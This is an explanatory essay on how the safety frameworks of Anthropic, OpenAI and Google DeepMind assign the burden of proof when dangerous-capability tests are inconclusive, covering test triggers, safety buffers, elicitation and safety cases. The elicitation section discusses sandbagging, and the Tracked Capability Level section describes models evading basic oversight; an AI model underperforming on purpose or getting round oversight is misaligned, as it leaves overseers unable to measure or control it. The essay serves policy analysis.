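# Rule-in and rule-out wording in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

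## The three frameworks and the two kinds of rule

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to protections for any model that has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes such a framework as a developer's plan for assessing and reducing the risks of all its frontier systems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has the Frontier Safety Framework. Other companies followed. Buhl and colleagues counted sixteen companies that had promised to publish a framework by early 2025, and by August 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models,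 listed twelve that had done so in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings together the large AI developers, describes the mechanism these policies share. Developers specify in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers then test each model for those abilities and use the findings in deciding what to do next.

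A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic long used its thresholds to decide which AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered set of protections, a model needed. Safeguards are the measures that keep a dangerous ability from causing harm, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits, and protection of the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy.

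All three companies have revised their frameworks, Anthropic seven times. Anthropic (2026) and Google DeepMind each keep a public list of versions. OpenAI explained its one full revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's reasons for the two latest versions of its framework. The table covers the period up to July 2026.

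| Framework | Version | Date | Purpose of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible rules and better tracking of compliance, after a review of the first year |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state CBRN programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders taken out of the scope of the ASL-3 security standard |
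| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite around safety roadmaps and regular Risk Reports |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
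| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Beta | December 2023 | First version, with a scorecard for each model |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Two thresholds, High and Critical; separate reports on safeguards; persuasion moved to other policies |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Exploratory approach to models that reason deceptively |
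| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation; fuller treatment of misalignment |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked Capability Levels, which give earlier notice of less extreme risks |

Many of these revisions are small. Anthropic's version 3.0 is the largest change of approach. In that version, Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem: overall catastrophic risk depends on several developers, so one company's restraint cannot keep it low. Anthropic therefore separated its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would change the Preparedness Framework too.

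### Rule-in and rule-out

Tests for dangerous abilities can be inconclusive, and a framework's strictness depends largely on what the company must do when they are. Under a rule-in standard, the company restricts a model only if there is evidence that it is dangerous. Under a rule-out standard, the company restricts a model unless there is evidence that it is not dangerous. Restricting a model can mean withholding it, releasing it with stronger safeguards or releasing it to fewer people. The company's default under uncertainty, meaning what it must do after an inconclusive result, is ordinary release under a rule-in standard and restriction under a rule-out standard.

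To see the difference, suppose that a company sets its danger threshold at 50% on a test of some harmful skill. A new model scores 35%, but the test is short, and the company calculates that the model's true pass rate could be anywhere from 20% to 55%.

Under a rule-in standard, the company needs evidence that the true rate is 50% or more before it must restrict the model. It has no strong evidence of this, because the best estimate is 15 points below the threshold and only the top of the range reaches it. The company therefore releases the model with ordinary protections. Under a rule-out standard, the company needs evidence that the true rate is below 50%. Because the range extends to 55%, the company cannot rule out a rate above the threshold and must restrict the model.

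A small test typically gives a range about that wide. If a model passes 7 of 20 tasks, a common formula for a 95% interval (Wilson's) puts the true pass rate between roughly 18% and 57%. If it passes 70 of 200, the score is still 35%, but the interval narrows to about 29% to 42% and the model meets both standards. A company therefore has much more reason to test further under a rule-out standard than under a rule-in standard, where a vague result can even help it. If the company demands firm evidence of danger, it could also release a model that scores 60% with a range of 45% to 75%.

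The interval covers only chance variation. It doesn't account for weak elicitation, which is a failure to draw out a model's full ability during testing. If the testers prompt the model badly or give it poor tools, the whole interval will be too low, and a dangerous model can pass even a rule-out standard. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, therefore recommends a safety buffer, so that a model triggers a warning some way below the real threshold.

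Under a rule-in standard, a company will sometimes release a dangerous model without safeguards, while under a rule-out standard it will sometimes put unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. The main argument for ruling out is that the first mistake is far worse when the feared harm is a mass-casualty weapon. The main argument against it is that no finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a company that applied the standard literally could end up restricting every capable model. How much of a burden this is depends on the safeguards, since filtering questions about dangerous pathogens is far less restrictive than cancelling a release.

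### The terms in AI testing

Anthropic has used "rule-in" and "rule-out" in its system cards, the testing reports it publishes with new models, usually to label a score on a particular test. The label does not by itself determine what the company must do. A company can run rule-out tests and still release a model that does not pass them.

The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) has the plainest example. Anthropic tested whether a model could carry out long, multi-step virology work. A score below 50% could rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, a score above 80% counted as a rule-in, and a score in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task, which was a rule-in, and 0.72 on the other, which was in the middle zone. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, both in the middle zone. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in threshold, and concluded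 from the wider set of results that the model did not need ASL-3.

The same card reports a real case like the invented 35% one. In a trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet access scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level up to which risk stayed acceptable, and 5 times as the level that would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic applied a rule-out standard and judged the result close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

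A rule-out test can show that a model lacks a capability, but not that it has one. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025), Anthropic set a conservative threshold of 0.6 on one set of AI research tasks. A lower score would rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, while a higher one would only call for closer scrutiny. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514. A test can also stop being useful for ruling out a capability as models improve. Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.7% on a virology quiz where human experts average 22.1%, and Anthropic wrote that the quiz was no longer valid as a rule-out because every recent Claude model had passed the expert level. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described its rule-out tests as early proxies for the capability thresholds themselves and reported that confident rule-outs were becoming harder as models neared or passed high scores on the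 tests.

The terms have spread beyond Anthropic's documents. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not clearly rule out the need for them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of this decision in *Claude 4 You*, arguing that only what a company can rule out matters.

Anthropic now uses the words "rule in" and "rule out" less. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), it explained that older versions of its policy required it to decide whether a given ASL applied for each model and each threat, so it presented its tests as evidence for or against a yes-or-no threshold. Under version 3 it must still address whether a model has crossed the thresholds, but it puts more emphasis on an overall assessment of risk. Results can still be unclear. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for help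 with novel biological and chemical weapons.

### Safety cases and the inability argument

A safety case starts from the rule-out side. Buhl and colleagues define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Safety cases have long been used in other industries. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and makers of aircraft and self-driving cars also write them. Clymer and colleagues proposed them for advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (March 2024), and in October Buhl and colleagues described how safety cases would fit the companies' frameworks.

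In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer sets an objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies evidence for each step of the argument, and specifies the scope within which the argument holds. In their example, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The reader of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise. Buhl and colleagues also require the developer to justify its safety framework, not just show that it complied, for example by explaining why a model under every capability threshold is safe enough to release. A safety case is one kind of affirmative case, which is an evidence-backed argument that risk has been reduced to an acceptable level.

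Clymer and colleagues distinguished four ways a developer can argue that a model is safe. The first, the inability argument, is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards in place. The others are that the model could not cause one given the control measures around it, that it behaves well although it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

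*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a safety case for cyberattacks. The developer first lists the easiest ways a model could add to cyber risk, such as lifting a technical novice to the level of an apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It then chooses tasks that stand in for those skills and tests the model on them. If the model does no better than the apprentice baseline, and the tasks and test conditions represent the real world well, the developer may conclude that the model cannot provide that lift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some of the template's claims could prove false.

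They also observe that developers largely rely on inability arguments, explicit or implicit, for current systems. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR makes the same point about low benchmark scores. A low score can support the conclusion "We tested hard and the model cannot do it", which meets a rule-out standard, or "We saw no sign that it can", which meets only a rule-in standard. A company can shift from the first conclusion to the second without any change in its test results.

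Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related criticism of the whole literature on safety cases for frontier AI. They argue that it tends to start at release and call a system safe because the developer could not find problems with it. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because its makers took careful engineering decisions throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only one part of the argument. They want a safety case that follows the system from design to retirement.

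One of their examples concerns the burden of proof. For familiar kinds of cyberattack, Goemans and colleagues ask the developer to show inability by testing. For novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance, they accept monitoring after release, with a promise to revise the case if monitoring finds a problem. Feakins and colleagues object that evidence replaces argument here. In terms of the two standards, this is a rule-in default within a document presented as a rule-out. Goemans and colleagues can fairly reply that they say openly that testing cannot cover attacks of unknown form. Feakins and colleagues are also criticising a body of papers, so their objection does not show how well any company did its internal safety case. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in industries that have used them for decades.

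### Three questions, three burdens

A company can place the burden of proof at three points, because it has three different things to find out about a model:

- **Ability.** Does the model have a dangerous ability? The evidence comes mostly from tests, expert probing and trials with human participants.
- **Safeguards.** Do the protections around the model suffice? Here the company looks at how well refusals, filters and security hold up against people who try to get past them.
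- **Misalignment.** Does the model pursue aims that its developer did not intend? A model that deliberately underperformed in tests would distort the answer to this question and to the question of ability as well.

A company can use a rule-in standard for one decision and a rule-out standard for another in the same framework. For example, it might wait for evidence that a model is dangerous before acting, but then hold the model back until the company has shown that the safeguards work. Calling the whole framework "precautionary" or "permissive" would hide this difference.

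The order of the questions matters as much as the standard for each, because in all three frameworks the finding on ability largely decides whether the company must show anything on the later questions. Under a rule-in standard, the company in the 35% example would release its model without having to show anything about stronger safeguards, however demanding its rules on safeguards were. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a system that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level and, for advanced AI research abilities, before large-scale internal deployment as well.

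The effect is clearest for misalignment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case about misaligned models only once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, though Anthropic later volunteered reports on the risk of sabotage. OpenAI put deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards among its Research Categories, which it studies but which do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Its High and Critical levels apply only to tracked categories.

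## Which models are tested and with what margin

A company finds out whether a model has a dangerous ability only by testing for it. If a framework lets the company release an untested model, the company in effect presumes that the model is safe, however strict the rules are for the models it does test. The clauses on which models need testing, and when, therefore assign a burden of proof before there are any results to interpret.

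### What triggers a test

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to test for the abilities of the next AI Safety Level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months. Effective compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods, so a technique that doubles what a company gets out of the same calculation doubles effective compute. The three-month rule was meant to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run. Both rules applied even without any sign of danger.

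In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the calendar interval to six months. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to the shorter interval having forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Under version 2.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed comprehensive testing only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through it, or if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, called for it. A model was notably more capable if its scores on automated tests had risen as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would raise them, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used the calendar for these improvements because it had no good way to measure them.

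A model with three times the effective compute of its tested predecessor, finished four months later, would thus inherit the predecessor's result. Anthropic measured growth from the last fully tested model, so it could not avoid testing by scaling up in small steps. Two successive releases that each doubled effective compute would reach the fourfold trigger. The inherited result is useful only if the predecessor passed with enough margin to cover the later growth.

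Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold trigger. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and includes evaluations of its abilities, so Anthropic now assesses public models whether or not it finds them notably more capable. Between reports, Anthropic must separately analyse a new public model only if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The reports cover internal models only once Anthropic has determined that they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. The scope clause is therefore a rule-in standard for internal models, except that it always includes those Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

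OpenAI began with a tighter testing schedule than Anthropic's. In 2023 it promised to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", according to the summary reproduced in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. A sixteenfold increase in effective compute would therefore require four rounds of tests, compared with two under Anthropic's rule. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no such interval, and OpenAI did not include the change in its list of key changes. OpenAI now tests a model during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

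Version 2 applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address. This is a low bar, since OpenAI must test a model that might have reached High, not only one that probably has. The company puts no number on "plausible", but it counts every frontier model it plans to release externally, agents that substantially advance the frontier (even if only staff use them), and significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases. Doubt about a model's abilities is therefore a reason to test it, which moves the burden towards proof of safety.

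A footnote to the same clause shifts the burden of proof back for a large group of models, those that OpenAI derives from a model it has already found to be below High. OpenAI may derive them by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), fine-tuning, or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that the model needs less computing power). These models ordinarily need no additional safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred", so they are presumed safe unless there is evidence of a change.

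The presumption is reasonable for a quantised copy, which will rarely do better than the original, and OpenAI says it now releases models more often and needs methods that scale. It is weaker for fine-tuning, which can add abilities. OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. The presumption also depends on how far below High the parent model was. A modest gain that would not matter in a weak model could move a stronger one from just below the threshold to above it.

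The Preparedness Framework is also limited in scope because OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that tests can measure it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. A danger that nobody can yet measure triggers no test. OpenAI's Research Categories partly address this by committing the company to developing ways to measure such dangers.

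Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions built mainly on the same original training run count as the same model. Google reassesses such a version only if it has meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance that Google believes could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. To check for such changes, Google compares versions after each round of further training, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin, and it may rerun a lighter set of dangerous-capability tests. Google must therefore look for changes, whereas OpenAI's footnote lets OpenAI wait until it has a reason to suspect one.

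Google may also skip the assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers. To do so, reviewers must find the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a threshold.

### The 6x buffer

If a company tests only at intervals, a model can pass one test and become dangerous before the next. In its first policy, Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early. It aimed for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute between the point where a test triggers and the real danger threshold.

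Suppose a model with 100 units of effective compute passes its test. The alarm level must then be above 100 units, and the danger threshold, six times higher, above 600. The next test is due at 400 units, so even if the alarm level was only 101, the model will still be below the threshold then, with room for a further 1.5-fold growth. Anthropic wanted this extra room so that training could continue safely during the tests. The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests, because with a buffer of only 3x, the threshold could be just above 300 units and the model could cross it before the test at 400.

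This device moved the burden strongly towards proof of safety, because a passing result had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold to stay there until the next test. If a model failed the test before the stronger protections were ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume only after putting those protections in place, or after establishing that the test had been too cautious and writing a new one.

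This arithmetic assumes that the alarm really is six times below the threshold, that ability grows fairly smoothly with compute, and that testers draw out most of what the model can do. A sudden jump in ability could use up the whole margin at once. If the testers' methods miss gains worth a twofold growth in effective compute, a nominal 6x buffer is really 3x, which is smaller than the interval.

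In October 2024, after reviewing the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain, which it did not name, "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It had relied instead on empirical observations and rough predictions because its techniques could not give confident estimates of the buffer. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In that domain, a pass showed that the model was below the alarm level but did not reliably show how much further it could be scaled before becoming dangerous, so the fourfold interval between tests lost its justification.

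The same review found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step. One round of tests had also finished three days late. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. It deserves credit for publishing these findings about its own tests, but outsiders had no independent measure of how much of the buffer remained.

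Anthropic removed the 6x figure in version 2.0, saying that the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer. Instead, it had to establish that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Testers also had to forecast informally how much scores would rise with further training and better elicitation before the next round of testing. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold growth.

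The company still had to show that the model was far enough away, but it became harder for others to check whether it had done so. A reader can check a claim of 6x against the interval between tests, whereas "sufficiently far" depends on the forecasters' judgement. Version 3.4 sets no minimum distance.

### Early warnings and Tracked Capability Levels

Google has a similar margin but does not quantify it. Its early-warning evaluations measure how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, and it sets an alert threshold slightly below each level. The threshold is meant to flag a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. Google says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate.

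The logic is the same as in Anthropic's first policy, but nobody outside Google can repeat the calculation, because version 3.1 gives neither the size of the buffer nor a fixed interval between assessments. The alert also has milder consequences. It gives Google time to prepare, but the company does not have to prove anything before it continues. Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards but can mean moving the alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Anthropic in 2023 could also replace an overcautious test, but training stayed paused in the meantime and the change needed board approval.

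The Tracked Capability Levels, which Google added in April 2026, mark a lower level of danger. At a Critical Capability Level the feared harm is severe; at a Tracked Capability Level it is significant but not severe. Google has defined two so far:

- **CBRN uplift:** the model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack with significant harm.
- **Stealth and situational awareness:** the model understands its own setting and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further mitigations, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

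Unlike an alert, a Tracked Capability Level requires Google to assess the residual risk of any model that reaches it, meaning the danger that remains after safeguards. Google can release the model externally only if it judges that risk acceptable, but it must supply a safety case only at a Critical Capability Level. Google therefore has some burden of proof for models that previously only had to stay below the critical level. The second tracked level is itself a rule-out standard, since a model reaches it when Google cannot exclude the danger. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have no Tracked Capability Levels, so in those areas Google's duty to show that risk is acceptable still starts at the critical level.

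### Elicitation and sandbagging

All these margins are measured from a test score, and weak elicitation makes that score too low. OpenAI therefore tries to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. It tests at the highest settings, with the best available scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), and on a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. It still treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use, because elicitation techniques keep improving.

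If OpenAI applied this principle strictly, a score below a threshold could never by itself show that a model's capability was below that threshold. OpenAI would have to add an allowance for techniques that nobody has tried yet. It says that it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments and watches for new techniques, but it doesn't say how large the allowance is. Anthropic started from the same premise in 2023, when it wrote that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do, and its answer was to test with methods close to its best elicitation techniques.

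The companies also assume different attackers. Under its first framework, OpenAI fine-tuned models for dangerous capabilities before testing them, according to the summary in *OpenAI preparedness framework*. In version 2, it matches its testing effort to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it will release. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy instead told testers to assume that attackers might steal the weights, and required at least basic fine-tuning to improve tool use and reduce refusals. This approach is more demanding because testers must allow for attackers whom the company intends to keep out. Google makes an exception for AI research abilities because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does. It may therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside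 tests.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by the model, is a harder problem because better tools may not help. OpenAI could respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or by using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored had it tried. Suppose that a model passes 7 of 20 tasks (35%) and that 5 of its failures look deliberate. Counting those failures as passes raises its score to 60%, which would move it from below a danger threshold of 50% to above it.

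The upper bound is a rule-out measure because it counts the doubt against the model. But it applies only if OpenAI suspects sandbagging, so a model that underperforms undetected keeps its low score.

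## What it takes to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold

After testing a model, the company must decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, and its write-up of the evidence has to support a particular claim. The framework may also specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. This provision has the most effect on the burden of proof, because good tests on a capable model often leave the question open. Anthropic adopted such a provision in October 2024 and removed it in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave most inconclusive cases to judgement.

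### Anthropic's fixed tests and its argued case

In its first policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and specified in advance the "warning sign" tests that would show a model approaching the next level. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached that level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

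The decision after a test was almost automatic. If a model scored below the alarm threshold, it kept its existing safety level and Anthropic did not have to argue further. If a model set off the alarm before the protections were ready, the pause followed. On its own, this is a rule-in standard, because only a high score had consequences. Anthropic relied on the sixfold safety buffer to cover any doubt, so the standard's strictness depended on where Anthropic set the alarm.

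Fixed tests also go out of date. In its review of the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported that it had replaced version 1.0's placeholder autonomy tasks with ones it believed were a stronger test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours, although the old policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), version 2.0 dropped prespecified tests because they could miss new risks or be far more cautious than the real threshold required, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

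Version 2 of Anthropic's policy replaced the early-warning trigger with a requirement to show that a model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements after training. It set four criteria for showing this, the last of which was forecasting future test scores.

The first criterion required Anthropic to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models (combinations of attacker, method and harm), and a further case that it had not left out any that carried substantial risk. The second claim covers dangers the company has not thought of, so no test can establish it and Anthropic could only argue for it.

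The second criterion required the tests to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to explain why the tests came out as they did and check that a low score reflected the model's abilities, not a flaw in the test. A broken test that every model fails would trigger no warning under version 1.0, but it would not satisfy this criterion.

Under the third criterion, Anthropic had to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with the resources of a realistic attacker. The four criteria form a rule-out standard because they all concern what the model cannot do.

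Anthropic then collected the evidence in a Capability Report, in which it had to make an affirmative case that the threshold was sufficiently far away. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the report had established this. If it had, the model kept the ordinary ASL-2 protections. If Anthropic was "unable to make the required showing", the policy committed it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold."

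This is the clearest default under uncertainty that any of the three companies has written. It led to a precautionary designation, which Anthropic could make without believing that the model was dangerous, as long as it could not show otherwise. Anthropic then had to apply the ASL-3 protections and carry out a second assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

A footnote makes the clause a little less firm. In it, Anthropic expected that there might be a long period when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company was still "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction", and would "thus choose to implement" the stronger safeguards. The word "choose" could leave the company some discretion, or it could merely describe what the main clause already requires. The second reading fits the rest of the document better, because Anthropic's glossary defines the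 ASL-3 Standard as the protections required when a model cannot be certified as suitable for ASL-2.

The words "unlikely" and "strong evidence" cause more difficulty because Anthropic put no probability on either. A 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold is unlikely in everyday speech, yet few engineers would accept that risk for a mass-casualty weapon. A reader who stresses "unlikely" will find the standard much easier to meet than one who stresses "strong evidence".

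The clause also did not cover every danger equally. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks in version 2, only a promise to keep assessing them, so it could not conclude that a model was below one. For AI research, Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. A model that could do them was not treated as having crossed either threshold, but Anthropic would begin testing for the full thresholds, aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, and publish an update on its progress.

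The default was weakest at the highest threshold, which covered help to state weapons programmes. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, it expected to require ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet written.

### Whether version 2 lowered the bar

One can argue from the documents that version 2 weakened the burden on Anthropic, or that it kept and even increased it.

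One argument that version 2 weakened the burden is that it made Anthropic's obligations harder to predict. Under version 1.0, an outsider could in principle read the test, see the score and know what Anthropic had to do. Under version 2, two executives decided whether an argument written by their own staff was good enough. The company chose the tests, weighed the results and could change both without asking the board first. Version 2 also changed what happened when a model could do the autonomy tasks, requiring more tests where version 1.0 had required stronger safeguards. Anthropic's reason was that abilities at that level would not call for ASL-3, which may well be correct, but the same finding now had a milder consequence.

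The opposite case rests on what Anthropic had to do when a model scored below the alarm. In version 1.0, the low score was enough. In version 2, Anthropic also had to explain the score, defend its choice of threats and show that better elicitation would not change the conclusion. If any of these arguments failed, it had to apply the stronger safeguards, whether or not any score had reached the alarm.

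Two hypothetical models show how the versions differ. The first scores low on a test that measures the wrong skill. Anthropic would have cleared it under version 1.0, but would not clear it under version 2 if it applied the criteria honestly. The second scores high on an old test that is no longer a good measure of danger. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have stopped training until it had replaced the test or installed the protections. Under version 2, it could argue that the score was misleading and continue training.

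Version 2 therefore required more proof of safety than version 1.0 did, but made it harder for outsiders to check whether the proof was adequate. That difficulty would matter little if Anthropic judged its own evidence strictly. It did so at least once, in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

### What version 3 took out

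Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no Capability Report and no longer requires Anthropic to show that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic instead analyses each threat in periodic Risk Reports, which set out the risk that remains after safeguards, and promises to discuss "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the same wording.

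In version 2 of its safety framework, Anthropic had to establish that a model was below a threshold. In version 3, it has to state what it believes. It also promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", whereas it had earlier committed to building a case that the risk was absent. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 specifies what Anthropic must do if it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

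That omission allows two readings. Under the first, a rule-in standard, Anthropic gives a model ordinary treatment unless it believes the model is over the threshold, so doubt favours release. Under the second, Anthropic must still account for doubt, because it has to describe the remaining risk for every model that a report covers, including those below every threshold, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The explanation would have to include any doubt about whether a model is over a threshold.

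The second reading fits the purpose of the Risk Reports, but it requires Anthropic only to explain, not to restrict the model. The policy still contains language close to the old standard, saying that a developer "should make a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. But that language is in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The recommendations also apply to models that have reached a threshold, so they do not help when it is unclear whether a model has reached one.

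For the lowest chemical and biological threshold, the missing default may make little practical difference. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It already has those protections, and extending them to a model that may or may not have crossed the threshold costs far less than building new ones. It is unclear from the framework whether Anthropic must extend them, and the question will mostly concern its smaller and cheaper models.

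### Why Anthropic found its thresholds ambiguous

Anthropic explained the rewrite on the day it published version 3.0. It had expected that reaching a threshold would be a clear event that it could present to other companies and to governments as evidence that everyone should act. Instead, it found the levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not say whether they had definitely passed it, because the science of evaluation could not settle the question.

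Biology is Anthropic's main example of what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. Passing these tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high either, because knowing about biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they finish.

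Anthropic had a similar problem with AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It said that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", so it also published one of its reports on the risk of sabotage.

Version 2 was a rule-out standard, so Anthropic could still make a decision when the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic says that in doubtful cases it had taken a precautionary approach and applied the safeguards. But the ambiguity weakened the public argument, because a government has much less reason to act when a company says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability than when it says it has found one.

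The difficulty of meeting the next level's requirements explains why Anthropic removed the default better than the weakness of the public argument does, since Anthropic could have kept the clause for its own models and accepted that others would not follow. Anthropic had managed ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but wrote that one company might find the protections for higher levels impossible to implement without collective action. It cited an analysis of how to protect model weights by RAND, a research institute, which judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible". If Anthropic had kept the rule-out standard, an inconclusive test near one of the higher thresholds could have obliged it either to meet a requirement that nobody can currently meet or to stop.

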